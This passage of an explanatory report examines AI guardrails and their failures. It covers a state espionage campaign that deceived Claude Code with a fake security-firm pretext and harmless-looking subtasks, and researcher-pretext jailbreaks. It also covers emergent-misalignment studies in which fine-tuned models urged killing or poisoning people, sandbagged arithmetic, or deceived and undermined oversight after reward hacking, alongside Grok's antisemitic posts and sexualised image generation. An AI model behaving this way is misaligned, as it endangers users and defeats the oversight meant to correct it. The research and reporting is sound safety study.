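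Meanwhile, attackers were doing more serious damage with ordinary hosted models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming assistant, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers aimed Claude Code at about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

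The spies deceived Claude without removing its guardrails. They told it that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Safety training had taught Claude to refuse requests that it recognised as harmful, but it did not recognise these. Models also annoy honest security testers by refusing legitimate requests. Both problems arise because a model has little information about a user's purpose except what the user tells it.

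Hadley's tests suggest that even crude deception often works. His team asked 27 models for help with terrorism, wording each request in three ways. When the user openly wanted to cause harm, the models complied 17% of the time. When the user claimed to be a researcher and asked for the same thing, they complied 42% of the time. The team sent no follow-up messages, so a persistent user would probably succeed more often. In 15% of all responses, the model warned the user that the request was dangerous and then answered it.

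Uncensored chatbots are therefore convenient for someone who already knows how to mislead an ordinary one. Until recently, even the best open-weight models were much less capable than Claude or ChatGPT, so a spy agency had good reason to put up with Claude's guardrails. That reason is weaker now that GLM-5.3 can build attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview.

The comparison also makes hosted models look worse than uncensored ones, perhaps by a wide margin, because misuse of hosted models is more likely to become public. Anthropic could describe these operations in detail because they ran on its servers, where it could study them, close the accounts and warn the victims. If the same group had used an altered model on its own machines, investigators might have found the intrusions without learning that AI was involved. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that once a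 developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the means to detect misuse, withdraw the model or improve its safeguards.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Hadley would like developers to build refusal so deeply into a model that nobody could remove it without ruining the model's abilities. He says no maker of open-weight models has convincingly shown how to do this. The main alternative is to limit the dangerous knowledge a model contains, so that removing its refusals exposes little.

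O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, the source of the tenfold advantage that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for filtering training data. They trained several fairly small language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material about biological threats. The models trained on filtered text did little better than guessing on questions about such threats, but did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

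The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, but the models still resisted. They could, however, use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for instance through a search tool. For biology, then, much of the danger comes from specialised knowledge that a developer can leave out of the training data, though a user who has the right documents can still supply it.

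Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its open-weight models, in August 2025, it assumed that somebody would remove the refusals and tested how dangerous the result would be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it at biological threats and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both areas. At biology, it was at most slightly better than other open-weight models already available.

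Hadley wrote in 2026 that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published an attempt to strip its own guardrails. OpenAI's study comes close to what he was asking for, although it measured what an altered model could do and not how well the guardrails resisted removal. A developer deciding whether to publish a model has more use for a measure of its abilities, since the guardrails will come off anyway. The study treated those abilities as the source of danger, and OpenAI judged them low enough in 2025. A developer could not assume the same about a model with the hacking skills of GLM-5.3.

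Filtering the training data would probably do less to lower a model's hacking skills, because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. Attacking a browser requires reading unfamiliar code, noticing a mistake and working out what follows from it, and fixing the browser requires the same skills. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general chatbot, but programmers wouldn't use one trained without programming material. The danger in this field therefore comes largely from the general ability that customers want.

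## Retraining experiments that produced a hostile chatbot

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, to write computer code with security flaws. Users have to ask an uncensored chatbot for harmful content to get it, but the retrained model praised Nazis and proposed enslaving humanity in reply to questions that had nothing to do with code.

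A few months later, an essay in the *Wall Street Journal* presented a similar experiment as showing what lies beneath a chatbot's safety training. If that is right, removing the guardrails exposes hostility that was already there. Betley's group had already tested a version of this idea by fine-tuning another copy of GPT-4o simply to comply with harmful requests.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

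The discovery was an accident, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Researchers were studying whether models can describe habits they pick up in fine-tuning. They had trained one model on 6,000 examples, each pairing a simple programming request with code that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws. When the researchers asked the model to rate the security of its code out of 100, it answered 15. It rated its own alignment at 40, which made them curious. They asked it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give, and then tried harmless questions.

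When asked "What is your wish?", the model replied that it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. It also advised a user who was tired of her husband to poison him. The training examples contained only code. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

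Most of the model's answers were still normal. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the experimenters picked the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting behaviour. The lower figure is therefore a better estimate of how often the model turned hostile, though even 5.9% would be intolerable in a product with millions of users.

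Before publishing, the group asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible findings would be, and the researchers rated the actual findings as highly surprising, according to the commentary *On Emergent Misalignment*. Other groups soon produced the effect with different data. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Imperial College London retrained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports, and got malicious answers 40% of the time.

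Insecure code is a less reliable trigger. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open-weight models twice on the same kind of code. Only two, both very large, became misaligned both times. In most of the affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before it became misaligned, so stopping the training early would have avoided the problem. They call it "an avoidable training artifact". But Owain Evans, who led the original study, said in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the gap between models trained on insecure and secure code appeared very early in training. The disagreement may come partly from measurement, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the misalignment rate changes substantially when a different AI judge scores the same answers.

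### A model that had only lost its refusals

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned three other kinds of model for comparison.

| Training examples | What the comparison tests | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | The main experiment | 20% on the selected questions, 5.9% on the larger set |
| Secure code | Whether any fine-tuning on code has this effect | None |
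| Insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | Whether the code matters or the apparent intention behind it | Almost none |
| Mostly harmless answers, plus some that comply with harmful requests | Whether losing refusals is enough | Almost none |

The last of these most resembles an uncensored chatbot. The researchers called it "jailbroken", although they had changed the model itself. According to *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, 98% of its training examples were harmless, and in the other 2% the assistant complied with a harmful request.

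This model accepted harmful requests but rarely gave a malicious answer to an innocent question. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, including the one to explain napalm, but it volunteered violent suggestions to people who had not asked for them. Losing refusals and becoming hostile are therefore different changes, since each model showed one largely without the other.

A model without refusals mainly endangers the people its user wants to hurt, but a hostile model can also endanger the user, who may be bored or unhappy and has no reason to expect dangerous advice. A test that counts refusals would miss this hostility and make the insecure-code model look fairly safe.

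However, the comparison is weakened by a difference in the training data. Every example in the main experiment taught bad behaviour, but only one in fifty of the examples used to train the compliant model did. A developer who wants a model that never refuses will use a much larger share of such examples.

### Training a model to comply with everything

In 2026, researchers in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which both train AI safety researchers, tested whether heavier training of this kind makes models misaligned more broadly. They began with five existing models: helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; Jinx, a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B; and a newer Qwen model with its refusals removed by abliteration. They gave the models the eight questions from the original study and a standard set of harmful requests. They also tested for power-seeking,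 agreement with users' delusions, and deliberately poor work.

Jinx was often badly misaligned. It recommended crimes and dangerous acts, and expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and most of them expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Even this preference is unwelcome in a powerful system. The abliterated Qwen model also showed some misalignment, but less than Jinx.

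Most of the models also agreed with users' delusions, perhaps because training that discourages refusal also discourages disagreement. Most kept helping with harmful requests after a system prompt told them to refuse. Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests despite its training, and when it complied, it often expressed regret if the user asked about it afterwards. Jinx did the same. The researchers concluded that these models had learned compliance only superficially.

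Removing refusals did expose a political bias that was already in the model, though such a bias is very different from a wish to harm people. The original Qwen model gave answers slanted towards the Chinese Communist Party in 72.5% of tests on politically sensitive subjects, and it refused in many of the others. The abliterated version no longer refused, but 96.5% of its answers were slanted.

The researchers did not know exactly how other people had trained the existing models, so they also trained one small Claude model and two Qwen models themselves. They used examples of compliance with harmful requests, along with mathematics problems to preserve the models' general abilities. The models became somewhat misaligned, generally more so as training went on. Training with the same amount of harmless material in place of the harmful examples did not produce such severe misalignment, so the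 examples of compliance were probably responsible.

The researchers then wrote a description of a model that complies with every request but otherwise has a stable, decent character, and trained new versions on it. These models still complied with harmful requests but gave fewer misaligned answers. However, they often agreed with delusions, and some deliberately did badly at arithmetic when a good score would have interfered with a goal they had been given.

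*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports a similar but milder case at OpenAI. A helpful-only GPT-4o that the company used for internal evaluations gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, all in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. OpenAI had not known about this behaviour. The model showed no general hostility, but suggesting suicide would be reason enough never to release it to the public.

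Training a model to comply can make it misaligned, but how misaligned it becomes depends on the model, the training examples and its other training. This matters for safety tests that use models with reduced refusals, such as the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A tester who sees such a model misbehave can't assume that the public version would do the same, or that the reduced refusals are the only difference between the two.

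### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies of the model on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and every copy became misaligned. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that the copy trained on bad car advice, when asked for ten ways to make money quickly, listed robbing a bank first.

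The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the activity inside a neural network into many distinct patterns, some of which correspond to ideas a person can recognise. Out of 2.1 million patterns, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after the bad training, and strengthened or weakened each one to see how the chatbot's answers changed.

One pattern had an especially strong effect. When the researchers strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a cartoon villain, and when they weakened it in the misaligned copies, the copies behaved better. To find out what the pattern represented, they searched ordinary text for the passages that activated it most. These were mostly quotations from morally dubious figures, including a Nazi war criminal and a villain from fan fiction. The researchers named the pattern the "toxic persona". Several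 other influential patterns were related to sarcasm.

During pretraining, a model learns to imitate all sorts of people, and later training makes it answer as a helpful assistant. A helpful assistant would hardly ever slip a security flaw into a beginner's program, but a malicious character might. The researchers therefore suggest that fine-tuning on insecure code can make flawed code more likely by strengthening the malicious character, which is also hostile toward humanity. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops a general theory along these lines, in which pretraining supplies many characters and later training selects and refines one.

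This would also explain why training on the same insecure code did little damage to the model's behavior when the user in the examples had asked for it. A helpful teacher might well write flawed code for a class, so learning from those examples would not require the model to adopt a different persona.

Wang and colleagues reversed the effect with very little training. After they fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to almost zero. Fine-tuning on good health advice worked nearly as well, even though the misalignment had come from training on code. On a wider range of tests, however, some kinds of bad behaviour remained slightly more common than in the original model.

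The repair may also be less complete than ordinary tests suggest. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model passed the usual tests, but when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the insecure code, about 0.4% were misaligned, ten times the rate without that format.

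That is still rare, but misaligned answers were much more common when the researchers mixed the good and bad examples together, as a careless developer might. A GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was one-fifth insecure code almost always behaved well on ordinary questions, but it gave misaligned answers to 22% of questions in the code-like format. The finding of almost no misalignment from code written for a class also needs qualifying. When Dubiński and colleagues worded questions like the classroom requests in the training data, they found a misalignment rate of 7.1% in GPT-4.1, a later model, but only 0.3% in GPT-4o.

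Few people would produce this effect by accident. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, says fine-tuning on harmless data practically never caused it. A more realistic danger is that a developer rewards bad behaviour without noticing. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on real programming problems did not become hostile, but it deceived people more and interfered more with oversight.

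### What models learn from text about AI

If a model's characters come from its pretraining text, changing the text should change them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four fairly small language models from scratch. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for the third model) or well (for the fourth).

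The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions, such as building a successor with its developers' goals or one with the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any safety training. The invented documents described situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

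| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that extended to situations the documents did not cover. The bad examples had a much smaller effect, and none in those other situations. One reason may be that ordinary web text already contains plenty of stories about dangerous AI.

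A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the first model, at 45%, may have had no strong tendency in either direction. Choosing an action from a list is a weak test of what a model would do if it could act. These models were also far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots.

Safety training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. Afterwards, when a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that safety training may more easily correct behaviour that is common in a model's training data.

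### "The Monster Inside ChatGPT"

Early news coverage reported the strange answers and left their cause open. Fortune (2025), for example, quoted the researchers' summary, which attributed the behaviour to training on insecure code. Cameron Berg and Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio, a company that offers AI alignment services, went further in their *Wall Street Journal* essay *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (2025). They wrote that it had taken 20 minutes and $10 to show that "disturbing tendencies lie beneath [OpenAI's] flagship model's safety training".

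Berg and Rosenblatt fine-tuned GPT-4o on a few examples of insecure code, then asked it more than 10,000 neutral questions about the future it wanted for various groups of people. Some answers called for the elimination of Jews or of white people, and others described controlling members of Congress like puppets. They compared AI systems to the Shoggoth, a shapeless monster from the stories of H. P. Lovecraft, and safety training to a friendly face that developers paint on it. They said they had shown their results to senators and White House staff.

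In their essay, Berg and Rosenblatt included the most important facts against their own interpretation. They said they had retrained the model and that the unmodified GPT-4o gave "universally positive" replies to the same questions. But they also described the hostile answers as "unprompted" and did not mention that a model trained only to comply with harmful requests had shown almost no hostility. A reader could easily have concluded that ChatGPT was already hostile and that the experiment had only exposed this hostility.

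### Did the retraining reveal the hostility or create it?

The training data favors Berg and Rosenblatt's reading. A few thousand pieces of flawed code can't teach a model about Nazis, so GPT-4o must have learned about them earlier. OpenAI's work supports this, since the toxic persona corresponds to characters in ordinary text. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University who was not involved in the original study, told Quanta Magazine that the methods for aligning models seemed "highly superficial".

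There is also some evidence that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away earlier training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better at the start tended to worsen more, although they caution that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) analyzes models' internal structure and argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes their alignment.

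A milder version of this view is that the retrained model has lost its inhibitions without becoming evil. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes a repeat of the original experiment in which the model, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, said it would make kindness mandatory. Its answers about religion, and its answers when told to act drunk, also sounded more human than GPT-4o's. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may have undone OpenAI's training and left something closer to the original text predictor. It acknowledges that some results did not fit this explanation, and a member of the original team replied that the replication should have compared its model with the controls.

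Those controls are the main evidence that retraining created the hostility, rather than releasing hostility that safety training had held back. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o, which had never been taught to refuse harmful requests, showed no general hostility until Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on bad advice. It then became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training. The lack of safety training was therefore not enough to produce the behaviour. Safety training may still offer some protection, because helpful-only models became more misaligned than ordinary ones in a separate experiment that used rewards instead of examples.

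Evans reported that base models, which have had no safety training to lose, also became misaligned when his group fine-tuned them on insecure code. They became more misaligned than finished chatbots tested in the same way.

The classroom control is even harder to reconcile with the idea that safety training hides a hostile model. Both models learned to write the same insecure code, and only the users' requests differed. If learning to write this code had simply removed the safety training, both models should have become hostile, but with GPT-4o only one did. The later finding about GPT-4.1 weakens this argument for that model, though its misaligned answers appeared only when the questions resembled its training data.

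If so little training can move a model in either direction, there is no good reason to call the hostile version the real one. The ease of reversal doesn't settle which version is real, however. Berg and Rosenblatt, who dismissed OpenAI's repair as "putting makeup on a monster", could say that the 120 examples only hid the hostility again.

The essay was therefore right that GPT-4o could already imitate hostile characters, but wrong to treat that ability as a tendency that safety training had been suppressing. The tendency came from fine-tuning on insecure code. The removal explanation does not fit very well either, because the researchers mostly left the model's refusals in place and taught it a new kind of bad behaviour. Unlike most real incidents, this one can be compared with what happened without the fine-tuning, since the original GPT-4o answered the same questions and almost never gave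 a hostile reply.

Berg and Rosenblatt's proposal that developers shape a model's "core" instead of censoring its output is better supported than their explanation of the problem. Tice and colleagues did something similar by training a model on documents about well-behaved AI. They got most of the benefit by adding these documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training, so a developer could try this on an existing base model without starting again.

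## Grok after xAI loosened its rules

Betley's group needed thousands of training examples to turn GPT-4o hostile, but Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Hitler on the social network X in July 2025 after a change to its written instructions. Six months later, X users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised pictures. xAI had loosened existing rules before the first incident, but there is little sign that it had ever put adequate rules in place to prevent the second.

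### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Grok has an account on X, where it answers users in public. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that over that weekend xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. This part of the prompt was public, so journalists soon noticed the line.

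xAI made a second change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, when it updated some of the code behind Grok's X account. The update brought back old instructions that the company had stopped using. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI said this was unexpected. On Tuesday Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted other antisemitic messages. Burke (2025) reports in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* that many of the posts were replies to users' prompts. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on Tuesday.

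xAI then made several changes almost at once. It deleted some of the posts, took out the "politically incorrect" line, and announced that it had begun blocking hate speech before Grok posted. For a while Grok answered only with pictures or not at all, as The Decoder reported. xAI later removed the old code and published a new system prompt. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned on Wednesday morning without indicating whether the posts had anything to do with it.

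### The three lines that xAI blamed

On 12 July xAI apologised in a statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on a blog. xAI said it had traced the behaviour to three of the instructions by running ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones cause an effect. One instruction described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were to match the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".

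Only the first instruction reads like a loosened rule. The other two are ordinary style advice. But xAI found that the instructions sometimes led Grok to ignore its "core values" to engage the user. Grok also repeated the leanings of earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. Musk had similarly written on 9 July that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". A company can therefore weaken a guardrail by adding a sentence about tone, without deleting any rule against hate speech.

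### How close the July episode comes to an experiment

xAI accidentally came close to running the same model with and without a guardrail. It changed Grok's instructions at a known hour, the behaviour changed by the next morning, and the company withdrew the new instructions that afternoon. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". If so, Grok would probably not have posted the tirade that Tuesday under the previous day's instructions.

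The episode does not clearly show which instructions caused the posts, though, because the public "politically incorrect" line was in force at the same time as the old instructions, and xAI withdrew both on the same day. The timing somewhat favours xAI's account, since that line had been there since the weekend and the tirade came after the Monday night update. The end of the posts does not prove that withdrawing the instructions would have been enough, because xAI also stopped Grok's text replies and added a check for hate speech. The ablations could settle both points, but xAI gave no figures in its explanation for how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line.

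The timing also doesn't explain why Grok praised Hitler. None of the three lines mentions Jews, Nazis or race, and a chatbot told to be blunt and engaging could have just made rude jokes. The antisemitism must have come from the threads Grok was answering, from its training, or from both. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) thinks that training and the material Grok draws on probably played a part, and treats the episode as one of four revealing incidents.

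On the day of the apology, Musk also blamed the foundation model, which xAI had called irrelevant to the cause. He wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both "mechahitler" and the opposite political extreme. He said he had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The two accounts could both be true if the instructions set off the posts and the model's training determined how bad they were.

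On that reading, a differently trained model might have responded to the same three lines with sarcasm at worst. OpenAI's discovery of a "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o makes this plausible, because models may differ in how easily an instruction brings out such a persona. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same instructions and threads and counting the hateful replies. The July episode is good evidence that the instructions triggered the harm, but it can't establish how much of the severity was due to Grok in particular.

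### Photographs edited on request

On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs with Grok, according to The Independent. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the Grok account between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Many users had asked Grok to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses, and it posted the results in public, where one woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a picture of herself.

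Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The campaign group AI Forensics published first, on 5 January, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). Conger and colleagues made an estimate for the *New York Times*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, produced the most widely quoted figures, which appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

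| Who counted | Images examined | Finding | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | About 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger | None given |
| *New York Times* | 525,000, posted from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 of 4.6 million, from 29 December to about 8 January | 65% were sexualised, including 101 images of children | 3 million, including 23,000 of children |

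All three used AI programs to classify the pictures, though the *New York Times* reporters also checked a selection by eye. Their estimate is lower than CCDH's partly because they counted only women and counted conservatively. CCDH included men and children, and its definition of "sexualised" covered anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's bikini picture. The definition also did not depend on whether the person had consented, so three million is not a count of victims.

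The figure for children is less certain, because CCDH scaled it up from 101 pictures. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could add to the error. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) overstates the finding when it refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, since 23,000 was a central estimate and a picture of a child in swimwear is not necessarily illegal. AI Forensics' 2% figure measures something different, because it covers every picture of a young-looking person, sexualised or not.

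Even the lowest total is very large. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work to make than still images, but people had to seek out that forum, whereas Grok posted its pictures on a major social network.

### What xAI restricted

On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it announced that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

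In June, *Wired* reporters found that Grok's website still hosted dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

These changes allow a rough comparison of Grok with and without a guardrail. The fall after 8 January is weak evidence, because charging for a feature reduces every use of it. The 14 January rule is stronger evidence, because it targeted the content, and Grok's public account largely stopped making the most common kind of image. xAI took about two weeks to add the rule. Adding it before launching the editing feature would probably have prevented a large share of the public images, though not the private ones.

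### Removed, or never installed?

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, sued Musk's companies in November 2026. The complaint, as quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), alleges both that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and that they "declined to implement these safeguards". Vergnolle similarly writes that Grok's guardrails were "removed, or never built".

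The evidence mostly suggests that the guardrails were never built, rather than removed. The editing feature was days old when the flood of images began, so no earlier, safer version of it was in general use. People had already reported in May 2025 that Grok would put women into bikinis and lingerie. According to the Virginia complaint, Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and a caution that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean someone was under age. xAI had also advertised a "spicy mode" for nudity. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025.

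"Stripped out" therefore makes more sense as a comparison with other companies' products than with an earlier Grok. When a company removes a guardrail, investigators can look for the decision, compare behaviour before and after it, and ask for the old version back, none of which is possible if the guardrail never existed. A law or company policy against removing guardrails also would not have covered the photo-editing feature, but a duty to test products before release might have caught it.

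The word "removal" better fits what happened in July 2025, because xAI's new instructions overrode limits that Grok otherwise followed. But xAI announced its check for hate speech only after the posts had appeared, which suggests that Grok previously had no such filter or a poor one.

As with Stable Diffusion, users asked for the images, so Grok's tendencies explain little about them. But Grok ran on xAI's servers, and xAI could have blocked the requests at any time. xAI's choices therefore explain more of the harm here.

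### Investigations and lawsuits

Governments reacted within days, and several blocked Grok outright until X promised changes.

| Place | Main actions |
|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January and restored access on 23 January |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January and lifted the ban on 21 January |
| Japan | Asked X's local subsidiary for improvements on 9 January, under a law without penalties |
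| Britain | Ofcom, the communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January; the data protection regulator followed on 3 February |
| European Union | The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January |
| France | Ministers reported the images to prosecutors on 2 January; police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February |
| Ireland | The data protection regulator opened an investigation in February; police had 244 cases by March |
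| Canada | The privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had broken privacy law |
| United States | California began investigating on 14 January; Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November |

Official alarm is a poor measure of what ordinary users thought. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said on 6 January that the platform had just had record engagement, though he did not mention the images.

The larger investigations have moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open when the regulator updated it on 14 October, and Ofcom had not yet issued provisional findings. It had dropped the part about children's access to pornography after X fixed a fault unrelated to the Grok reports, and was concentrating on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But in February it had concluded that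 xAI, which built the image generator, was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) raised the similar question of whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok to its service, as EU law requires of large platforms. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had still not reached a decision in early December 2026, when a separate EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that new bans are the best answer while regulators have yet to enforce the existing rules.

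In France, the images became part of a wider criminal inquiry into X. Musk did not attend a summons for questioning on 20 April, and investigating judges took over the case in May. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation.

In the United States, victims sued before the states did. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in January, and three Tennessee teenagers sued in March. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million as it prepared to go public. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law. It also accuses the companies of misleading the public in January about how far their new restrictions went.

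xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames "bad actors" and says that it tightened its protections promptly. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. It was the company's first case against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, and xAI brought it while defending itself against plaintiffs who hold the company responsible for what Grok makes.

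## ChatGPT and the self-harm lawsuits

Families and former users suing over self-harm allege that ChatGPT encouraged dangerous thoughts in people who had often come to it for something else, such as homework, whereas the people who sued xAI objected to images that Grok's users had requested. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that Matthew and Maria Raine of California filed the first such suit against OpenAI. Their son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversation with ChatGPT. They sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

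The Raines allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm and designed ChatGPT to please people and keep them talking. OpenAI disputes the family's account but has acknowledged faults in ChatGPT that could produce such conversations even without a change in the rules.

### The rules that OpenAI changed

The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, describes a boy who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began confiding in it. The family alleges that the chatbot drew him away from his relatives, discussed methods of suicide with him, and continued after he showed it evidence of earlier attempts. The family connects this to two changes in OpenAI's written guidelines.

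| Date | What the guidelines told ChatGPT to do | What the family alleges |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse to discuss self-harm, with an answer such as "I can't answer that" | This rule put safety ahead of engagement |
| 8 May 2024 | Stay in the conversation, but do not "encourage or enable self-harm" | OpenAI dropped the refusal five days before launching GPT-4o, to keep people using ChatGPT |
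| 12 February 2025 | "Take extra care in risky situations"; self-harm was no longer "disallowed content" | OpenAI weakened the rules again two months before Adam's death |

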